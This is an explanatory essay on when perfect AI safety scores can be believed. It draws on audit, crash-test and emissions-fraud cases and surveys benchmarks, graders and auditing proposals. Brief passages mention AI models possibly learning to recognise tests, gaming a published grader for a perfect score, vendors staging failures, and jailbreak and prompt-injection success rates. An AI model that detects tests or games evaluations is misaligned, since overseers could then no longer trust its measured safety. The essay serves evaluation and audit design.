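In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado over its claim that its tool could tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, the model had been tuned to classify academic writing, and independent testing on general-purpose text put its accuracy at 53%. On an even mix of human and AI writing, random guessing would average 50%. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, issued that August, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the tool's effectiveness, to keep that evidence, and to notify customers of the settlement. The 98% figure might have been defensible for academic essays, but Workado had advertised the tool for much broader use.

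The claim closest to a perfect safety score came from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI system summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised that the system's rate of "severe hallucinations," or seriously wrong statements, was below 0.001%, which is fewer than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a fine. Under the settlement, if it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately.

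By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to support a severe-error rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If its reviewers caught only half of the severe errors, it would need 600,000.

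## What happened to perfect records in other audited fields?

An independent auditor, like the one Pieces Technologies may use under its Texas settlement, protects customers less if the company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it after a bad report. Most audit markets work this way, and a large experiment in India measured how this arrangement affected audit results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

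In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Factories normally hired and paid private firms to audit them. Each firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports.

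The low price of the audits was a reason to doubt them. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to study 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Factories under the ordinary system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

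To check, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same points. The results for factories under the ordinary system were:

| Readings | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Airborne particles, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% |
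| All pollutants, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% |

If the rechecks were right, at least a third of all passes were false. For particles, a pass gave the regulator almost no information. In the rechecks, 59% were over the limit, so the regulator could have put the chance of a violation at 59% before reading an audit report. After a pass, the chance was still between 56% and 63%.

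If factories had been controlling their pollution just enough to comply, the rechecks would also have clustered just under the limit. Advance notice may explain some of the gap, because factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters or turn down their boilers that day, whereas the rechecks were unannounced. But it doesn't explain why the rechecks also found more very low particle readings than the auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very clean factory.

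The auditors could have invented much lower readings but reported narrow passes, presumably because these were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. A safety score therefore shouldn't be trusted just because it includes a failure or two. A few failures are reassuring if someone counted them honestly, but a publisher who knows that readers distrust zeros could invent a near-perfect score as easily as a perfect one. No single report in Gujarat looked suspicious, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared many of them.

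### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to a reformed audit system. They drew each factory's auditor at random, so a factory couldn't replace one who found a violation. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the average cost of real measurements and left a small profit. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not when one would happen.

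In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues combined the changes because each would be easy to undermine alone. With higher pay alone, auditors could take the money and report as before. With rechecks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. With random assignment alone, the fee might not cover the measurements, or an auditor might demand extra money from a factory that couldn't replace the auditor.

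The reform removed about 80% of the false passes. Auditors' readings were 28.8 percentage points more likely than rechecks to show compliance under the ordinary system, and about 5 points more likely under the reformed one. Some misreporting remained, since 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of rechecks.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliant readings at factories in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. A buyer judging an audit should therefore ask how the auditor was hired as well as whether the auditor has a good reputation.

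The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but the timing suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy pay began. The researchers introduced that pay for every auditor in the group at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

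About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories. A few extremely high readings in the ordinary group also contributed, and capping the top 1% of readings cut the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

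The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against readings less than 50% over the limit.

According to J-PAL, Gujarat extended the reforms statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave audit fees to separate guidelines. Another clause refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company responsible for the project), which appears to conflict with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues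 that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another, random assignment may achieve much less when companies still control the fee.

### A completed checklist

A record can be false even when nobody is paying for a good result. Surgical teams using a safety checklist stop at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared a children's hospital's records with what observers saw in its operating rooms. The records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first incision, but teams typically carried out only about four of its 13 items. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Staff recorded their own compliance, and a check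 counted as done if the form was filled in.

*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases but performed its final stage less than half the time. The share of teams that completed the checklist varied widely.

High reported compliance doesn't guarantee better results for patients either. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) describes a study of more than 100 hospitals in Ontario, nearly all of which reported compliance above 90%. After they adopted the checklist, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. Teams may have ticked boxes without doing the checks, or they may have done the checks and gained little because their habits were already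 good, and we can't tell which from the compliance figures.

### Crash tests on one side of the car

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, introduced a crash test that imitates clipping a tree or pole. The car travels at 40 miles per hour, and only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles to strengthen them, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good."

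IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the passenger's door opened, and the structure pushed as much as 13 inches farther into the cabin than in the driver's-side test.

Engineers couldn't reliably find the problem by looking. With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue were visibly different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but both were much weaker on the passenger's side.

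The original ratings were accurate for drivers, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. An older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, produced no such imbalance in the two SUVs that IIHS checked. IIHS noted that testers in countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side, so companies selling the same model worldwide had a reason to protect both front seats.

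IIHS began rating passenger protection in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that the Ford Escape, which Ford had reinforced only on the driver's side, received a poor rating. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in another round. The two rounds, each covering seven vehicles, aren't directly comparable, but the better results are what you would expect if manufacturers improved whatever IIHS rated.

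The next gap was the back seat. IIHS revised its older test, which had been running since 1995, to include passengers there. *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs' Lagging Rear Passenger Protection* reports that only two of 15 small SUVs protected them well enough for a good rating.

### Volkswagen and Deepwater Horizon

Unlike the cars in the crash tests, which did protect drivers, Volkswagen's diesel cars only appeared to meet American pollution limits. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel movement. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted using the software.

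Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result every time. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Deepwater Horizon's safety record may have been accurate. The drilling rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, meaning one serious enough to keep a worker off the job. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from the well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers. Managers from BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on its safety record.

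A crew can prevent falls and crushed fingers through careful everyday work and still make a fatal mistake in preventing a blowout, which depends on the cement in the well, the correct reading of pressure tests and the equipment that seals the well in an emergency. Even a direct count of blowouts would have revealed little, because seven years without one rules out only rates above about 0.43 a year, by the rule of three.

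### When every client passes

Delve, an American startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Its main product is for SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accounting firm assesses how a company protects data. Large customers often ask a supplier for one before buying.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer who said their employer was a Delve client alleged that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions before any independent review and that audit firms simply approved them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer also alleged that Delve's software supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the writer, Delve told their company that it had never failed an audit.

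The post drew on hundreds of leaked draft reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

Delve denied the allegations, saying that it isn't an auditor and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report." By April, the startup accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). WeMoral reports that a class action followed. Neither development shows whether the allegations are true.

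Similar wording and a perfect pass rate don't prove fraud on their own, because audit reports use a lot of standard text and a good adviser may hold clients back until they are ready to pass. A better test is whether a client with poor security would fail. DeepDelver claimed that a few of the company's laptops lacked disk encryption, yet Delve still approved its compliance with HIPAA, the American law that protects health records. If that is accurate, the company was an accidental known-bad control, and its approval would be stronger evidence against the process than hundreds of similar reports about companies whose security nobody checked.

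### Why aviation's low figures are credible

In most recent years, commercial airlines worldwide have had fewer than ten fatal accidents in more than 30 million flights. That failure rate, less than one in three million, is far lower than most AI tests could measure, yet there is little reason to suspect airlines of hiding crashes.

Airlines would find it almost impossible to hide a crash. An airliner that doesn't arrive leaves missing passengers, air traffic records and usually wreckage. International rules also require an official investigation, and the investigators don't depend on the airline for their next job. In the United States, airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the agency that regulates them. Its investigators can examine flight recorders and publish findings that embarrass the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator.

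In aviation, mandatory reports also cover certain serious incidents in which nobody dies, so investigators can discover a problem before a crash. Because the number of flights is known, anyone can calculate the accident rate.

The airline industry's excellent safety record was accurate, but it could still hide a dangerous new design because most of it came from other aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

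### Which parallels carry over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat applies most directly to AI testing, since AI developers often choose and pay their outside testers. That isn't evidence that any particular tester, such as Trajectory Labs, has skewed its results. The incentives also differ, because the factories only needed to stay under a legal limit, while a developer using a test to promote its product gains more from a perfect score than from an ordinary pass.

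AI safety scores should be easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, which change from week to week. A developer can keep the exact version it tested and let another laboratory run the same prompts. Small differences between the two results would be normal, but a large gap would need an explanation.

The crash tests probably understate the problem for AI security, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed, while a car hits a tree or pole on its weaker side only by chance. But developers can fix a software weakness in days, which is faster than redesigning a car body. The Volkswagen case applies only partly, because Volkswagen had to write its test-detecting software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

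AI mostly lacks aviation's main safeguards. If an AI agent leaks a password or slips an error into a medical summary, the user may never notice, and nobody has a complete count of such failures. Failures that appear in public are easier to see. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies, alleging that the companies had told users their products were safe while the Grok chatbot produced sexualized images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, reports a nonprofit's estimate, based on a sample, that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images on the social network X in 11 days. The nonprofit didn't assess consent for this estimate. Outsiders can't sample a coding agent's private sessions the way they could sample images on a social network.

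These cases can't show how often perfect records are false. Volkswagen, Deepwater Horizon and Delve became well known because of a scandal, a disaster or an accusation, while accurate records seldom attract attention. The Gujarat study is different because it started with every eligible factory in two regions, whether or not anyone suspected the factory. But its finding that at least a third of passes were false applies to pollution audits there around 2010, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety tests.

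## What makes a safety number worth believing?

Eight checks can help readers decide whether to believe a perfect AI safety score, and each guards against a different way of being misled:

| Check | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run a known-bad control | A test that can't record failures | An extra run, and finding a suitable control |
| Use fresh or hidden items | Training on the test itself | Writing new items regularly, and less outside scrutiny |
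| Let someone else choose the tests and the tester | Easy tests and lenient testers | Loss of control for the developer |
| Promise to publish before testing | Dropping poor results | Possible embarrassment, and a reason to avoid hard tests |
| State the number of attempts and the uncertainty | Mistaking a small test for a large one | Almost nothing |
| Check the grader against people | Violations that the grader overlooks | Hours of careful reading |
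| Grade severity as well as frequency | Counting a rude reply and a deleted database as equals | Judgments that people will dispute |
| Compare the score with incidents in use | Tests that don't resemble real use | Monitoring, some loss of privacy, and time |

### Controls, hidden items and graders

A control is most informative when it fails only occasionally. A system that misbehaves on half the items shows only that the test can catch frequent misbehavior. If a control has a known failure rate of 1%, a sound test should record about seven failures over 720 independent attempts, while a test that misses nine failures out of ten should record fewer than one. If the control scores zero, readers should distrust every other zero from that test. Codex failed the Trajectory Labs test often enough to show that the attacks could work, but its failures are weaker evidence that the test would catch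 a rare one.

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends control submissions for tests of AI agents and a pilot in which human judges check the scoring. It also argues that tasks should be hard enough to challenge the best current systems, and that a test should report where a system went wrong as well as its average score.

Hiding a test's items protects it from contamination but makes it harder to inspect. Ghosh (2026) notes in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinize or build on. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because its prompts are public. Akhtar and colleagues found that secrecy doesn't keep a test from becoming saturated. A reasonable compromise is to publish a practice set written the same way as the hidden one, so outsiders can judge the style and quality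 of the prompts.

AI graders are cheap enough for large tests, but people still have to check them. RAND, an American research organization, found that in several cases an AI grader using a single set of criteria matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells outside testers in its *Best Practice* (2026) to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

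That comparison can make a reported zero interpretable. Suppose testers mix 50 known violations into a system's 12,000 responses, and the grader catches 45 of them and flags nothing else. Its true catch rate is probably at least 78%. Dividing the rule-of-three bound by 0.78 gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the system's violation rate, if the prompts are independent and the planted violations are no easier to spot than real ones. Without the planted violations, the reader would have no minimum catch rate, and so no upper bound on the violation rate.

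### Frequency, severity and exposure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Most of the 210 benchmarks (170) test only for risks their designers defined in advance, and most (143) rely on a single exchange with the model. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand, so they describe the counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

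A perfect score leaves no failures to grade for severity, but how bad a failure would have been still determines how low the upper bound on the failure rate has to be. Passing all 300 items on a test can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. That rate might be tolerable if the items tested for rudeness, but not if they tested whether an agent would delete a customer's database.

Frequency also depends on how often users ask for the thing being tested. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting a refusal score like this:

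exposure rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate or toxicity. Multiplying the model's failure rate on each topic by that topic's share of queries gives an estimated 1.1 failures per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hate or toxicity. The model was about twice as likely to fail on a hate or toxicity prompt, but the estimated number of failures was about six times as high because those queries were also more common.

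With a perfect score, the formula gives zero however common the queries are, so a reader should use the upper bound on the failure rate instead. If a model refused all 100 prompts about hate, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. If 0.14% of all queries are about hate, that would mean about 4 failures per 100,000 queries. This assumes that real queries are about as hard to handle as the test prompts, which is doubtful when the test prompts are unusually blunt or devious.

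Yu and colleagues then estimated what failures might cost. GPT-4 Turbo, another older model, failed 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright tests. They multiplied this rate by assumed figures for how many queries use jailbreaks, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit, how many queries a medium-sized platform handles and how much a court would award. This gave an expected liability of roughly $10,000 a year. Assuming higher damages, or a platform with a million daily users, raises it 100- to 1,000-fold. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration, and several of the inputs are little better than guesses. But it shows that a failure rate well under 1% can be trivial or expensive depending on facts that no benchmark measures.

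Their own trial benchmark, on conversations with American teenagers about mental health, shows how far exposure can dominate. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses equally often, 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mostly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. Anyone choosing between the two models should compare the equal failure rates. The burden is more useful for deciding which product to investigate first. (An AI model graded these responses. It agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, and a sample that small is consistent with anything from about 59% to 88%.)

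A safety score can be checked against records of real incidents. If the 0.42% upper bound for auto mode applied to real attacks, 10,000 of them should produce no more than about 42 successes. Several hundred successes would show that the test's attacks were weaker than the ones customers face. A low count would be less conclusive, since many successful attacks go unnoticed.

### Scoring the benchmarks

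In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed BenchRisk, a method of scoring how reliably a benchmark can inform real decisions. They read the public documentation for 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions.

Each failure mode gets a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgment, and a starting likelihood of 1. Multiplying the two gives the risk. Each precaution cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed. For example, the failure mode "developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times" has a severity of 0.8. Restricting testing on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. If two precautions each halve the likelihood,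 together they cut it to a quarter.

McGregor and colleagues then convert the points to a scale from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. Longevity is how well the test holds up over time. Correctness concerns bias in the results, comprehensiveness is coverage, consistency is freedom from random variation, and intelligibility is whether users will understand the results. Four safety benchmarks scored as follows:

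| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |
| AIR-Bench | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 |

Most of the 26 benchmarks did badly on longevity, largely because academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work, which makes contamination more likely. Publishing the grader can be just as damaging. A developer with AILuminate's grader could run every response through it, block any it marked unsafe, and get a perfect score.

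AILuminate came first overall, but it shares an author with BenchRisk. BBQ and an early version of AILuminate also share an author with BenchRisk, and both came well below AILuminate, so a shared author doesn't guarantee a high score. For three benchmarks, apparently these three, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores and BenchRisk's authors confirmed them. When five BenchRisk authors independently scored BBQ, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions.

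A high BenchRisk score is best read as a record of sensible precautions, not a measurement of how often the benchmark gives the wrong answer. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark authors score their own benchmarks without requiring evidence. Authors know their own tests best, but readers deciding whether to trust a test would have to rely on its authors' unaudited claims.

### Two attempts at credible scores

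AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose members support it financially and include companies that develop AI models. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories. For each language, MLCommons wrote 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of AI models tuned for the purpose grades the responses.

The headline result is a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent" instead of a percentage. MLCommons sets most of the scale by comparison with a reference model, which combines the results of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference model gave 200 unsafe responses to the 12,000 prompts, a system with 100 to 300 would be graded "Good," one with 301 to 600 "Fair," and one with more than 600 "Poor."

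These broad bands give a developer little reason to fix the last few failures or pretend to have fixed them. But as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) explains, the grade is not an absolute measure of safety. In the example, a "Good" system could still respond unsafely to one hazardous prompt in 40. The benchmark launched with tests of single exchanges only, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation, and it doesn't cover agents that take actions.

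Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers several kinds of behavior, including agents that cheat at ordinary tasks and agents that obey hidden instructions. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the items private, run new models on them and, according to the tracker, "publish every result." In early December 2026, the tracker contained 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%.

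Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. In one that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models serve as controls for one another. A zero for one of them would have been impressive because attackers succeeded against all the others.

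Even when every result is published, some models may have been tested on fewer benchmarks than others. Gemini 4 Neon's report has 8 results and GPT-6.2 Astra's has 16. Readers can still see the full list of benchmarks and notice which results are missing, which they can't do with a company's internal tests.

Gray Swan also has commercial interests. It supplied the automated attacker for Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and the tracker's changelog for December 2 lists a prompt injection result labeled Cygnet, the name of a Gray Swan product. The tracker's main page links to an independence policy but names no outside funder. Gray Swan and MLCommons are therefore less independent of the industry than an air crash investigator is of an airline, though neither lets the developer choose the test items.

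### What the rules ask for

The European Union has the most demanding official rules for these tests. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to a statement by the code's chairs on the Future of Life Institute's site. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

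An appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (sound methods), external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign must also submit a report on each model before release, including any external evaluations. Submitting a report doesn't make it public, so a buyer may still see only the figures the developer chooses to advertise.

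*European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the drafters discussed dropping the requirement for independent external evaluation but kept it in the final version. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A developer can skip outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The second exemption depends partly on the two models performing comparably on benchmarks. A saturated benchmark gives different models similar scores, so a developer could use it to justify skipping the external evaluation that would have distinguished them.

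American guidance is voluntary and less settled. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on choosing and running automated benchmarks and on analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. As of early December, NIST had not listed a final version among its updates.

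A companion document, NIST's AI 800-3, uses results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show that a fuller statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. That should help with ordinary scores, but any such method has little information to use when a system never fails.

The Best Practice document from the International Network builds on NIST's draft. It recommends that testers consider contamination, check whether leading models have saturated the benchmark, and confirm that it measures what they care about. But the document mainly covers tests of ability and explicitly excludes tests of safeguards (including automated refusal tests), agents, and how models tend to behave. These excluded tests are the ones that usually produce claims of 100% safety or a 0% attack success rate.

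NIST has also started a testing program that uses blind data, so developers can't see the items in advance (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't settle disputes about prompt injection soon (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but at the time it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders can't tell how much a pass is worth if the framework is unpublished.

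STREAM is a proposed standard for what developers should report, with no legal force. Its first version, in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), has 28 criteria in six categories and covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can apply the checklist to existing reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three from spring 2025. A complete report lets readers find a test's weaknesses, but a developer could meet a reporting standard by accurately describing a bad test.

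### How deep an audit has to go

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own loose estimates, and the dates for the higher levels assume that large investments began soon after January 2026:

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | When feasible |
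|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Basic failures in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results and careless testing | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas not sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
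| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors can run private tests and switch safety filters on and off, but they mostly trust what the company tells them. They couldn't rule out that a developer ran ten test suites and showed them only the best one. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. That second check would have exposed Qihoo. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

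The paper also proposes standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and at AAL-3 it would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit. The Gujarat experiment supports both ideas. However, several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including Apollo Research and METR, and these could gain business if audits became routine. The levels remain a proposal, so unless another body checked it, an audit labeled AAL-2 would be only as good as the auditor's own reading of the term.

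### What if vendors stage their failures?

If readers learn to distrust perfect scores, vendors may report a few harmless failures to seem credible. They could invent the failures, choose a test their system is sure to fail in some trivial way, or leave known faults unfixed. The narrow passes that auditors reported in Gujarat may have served the same purpose.

In the original example, with 100 items and a 10% chance of a defective test, a perfect score gave 81% confidence and a single failure gave 99.9%. A vendor with a perfect score therefore has an incentive to add one fake failure, which would raise confidence by almost 19 points. But if every such vendor did this, a report of one failure could also come from a bad system with a defective test. Confidence after one reported failure would fall to 88%, and readers could no longer tell an honest near-perfect score from a perfect score with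 a fake failure added.

Evaluators should reward evidence that the test was difficult, not imperfect scores. A known-bad control that fails the test provides this evidence without the vendor's own system having to fail. Confidence after a perfect score then rises to 99.99%, slightly higher than after a single failure, so the vendor gains nothing by staging a failure and has a small incentive to fix a real one.

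Keeping the test prompts hidden also makes a score more believable. A vendor that never sees the prompts can't deliberately fail a couple of harmless ones to look honest, and making the whole system worse for that purpose would hurt the vendor. When an outside group publishes results for many developers, rivals' failures are evidence that the test is difficult, and no single vendor can stage them.

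A vendor that runs its own test also picks its own control, and could choose a system so bad that any test would catch it. Requiring a control with a low failure rate would help, but someone would first have to measure that rate with a test that readers already trust.

As systems improve, testers may also lose their evidence that a test is hard. If every current model resists every known attack, testers have no failing model for comparison, and their scores of zero look the same as those from an easy test. They can keep an old, unsafe model as a control, but it shows only that the test still catches the mistakes old models made.

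A test can also be hard for bad reasons, as parts of SWE-bench Verified were. A safety test full of mislabeled or ambiguous prompts would make every system fail without measuring safety. Rewarding difficulty alone would encourage people to build such tests. So someone has to read the failures and confirm that a safe system could have avoided them.

Unfixed faults are the hardest part of the problem, because a vendor that leaves a minor fault alone to look credible behaves just like one whose engineers are busy with something worse. If the vendor published each known failure with its severity and repair date, the difference would show over time, though it would have to withhold details of attacks that still work. Only an auditor with access to internal records could check why a fault was still there. Most buyers won't have such an auditor, and a buyer in a hurry may still find 99.6% more convincing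 than 100%, much as online shoppers prefer 4.5 stars to five.
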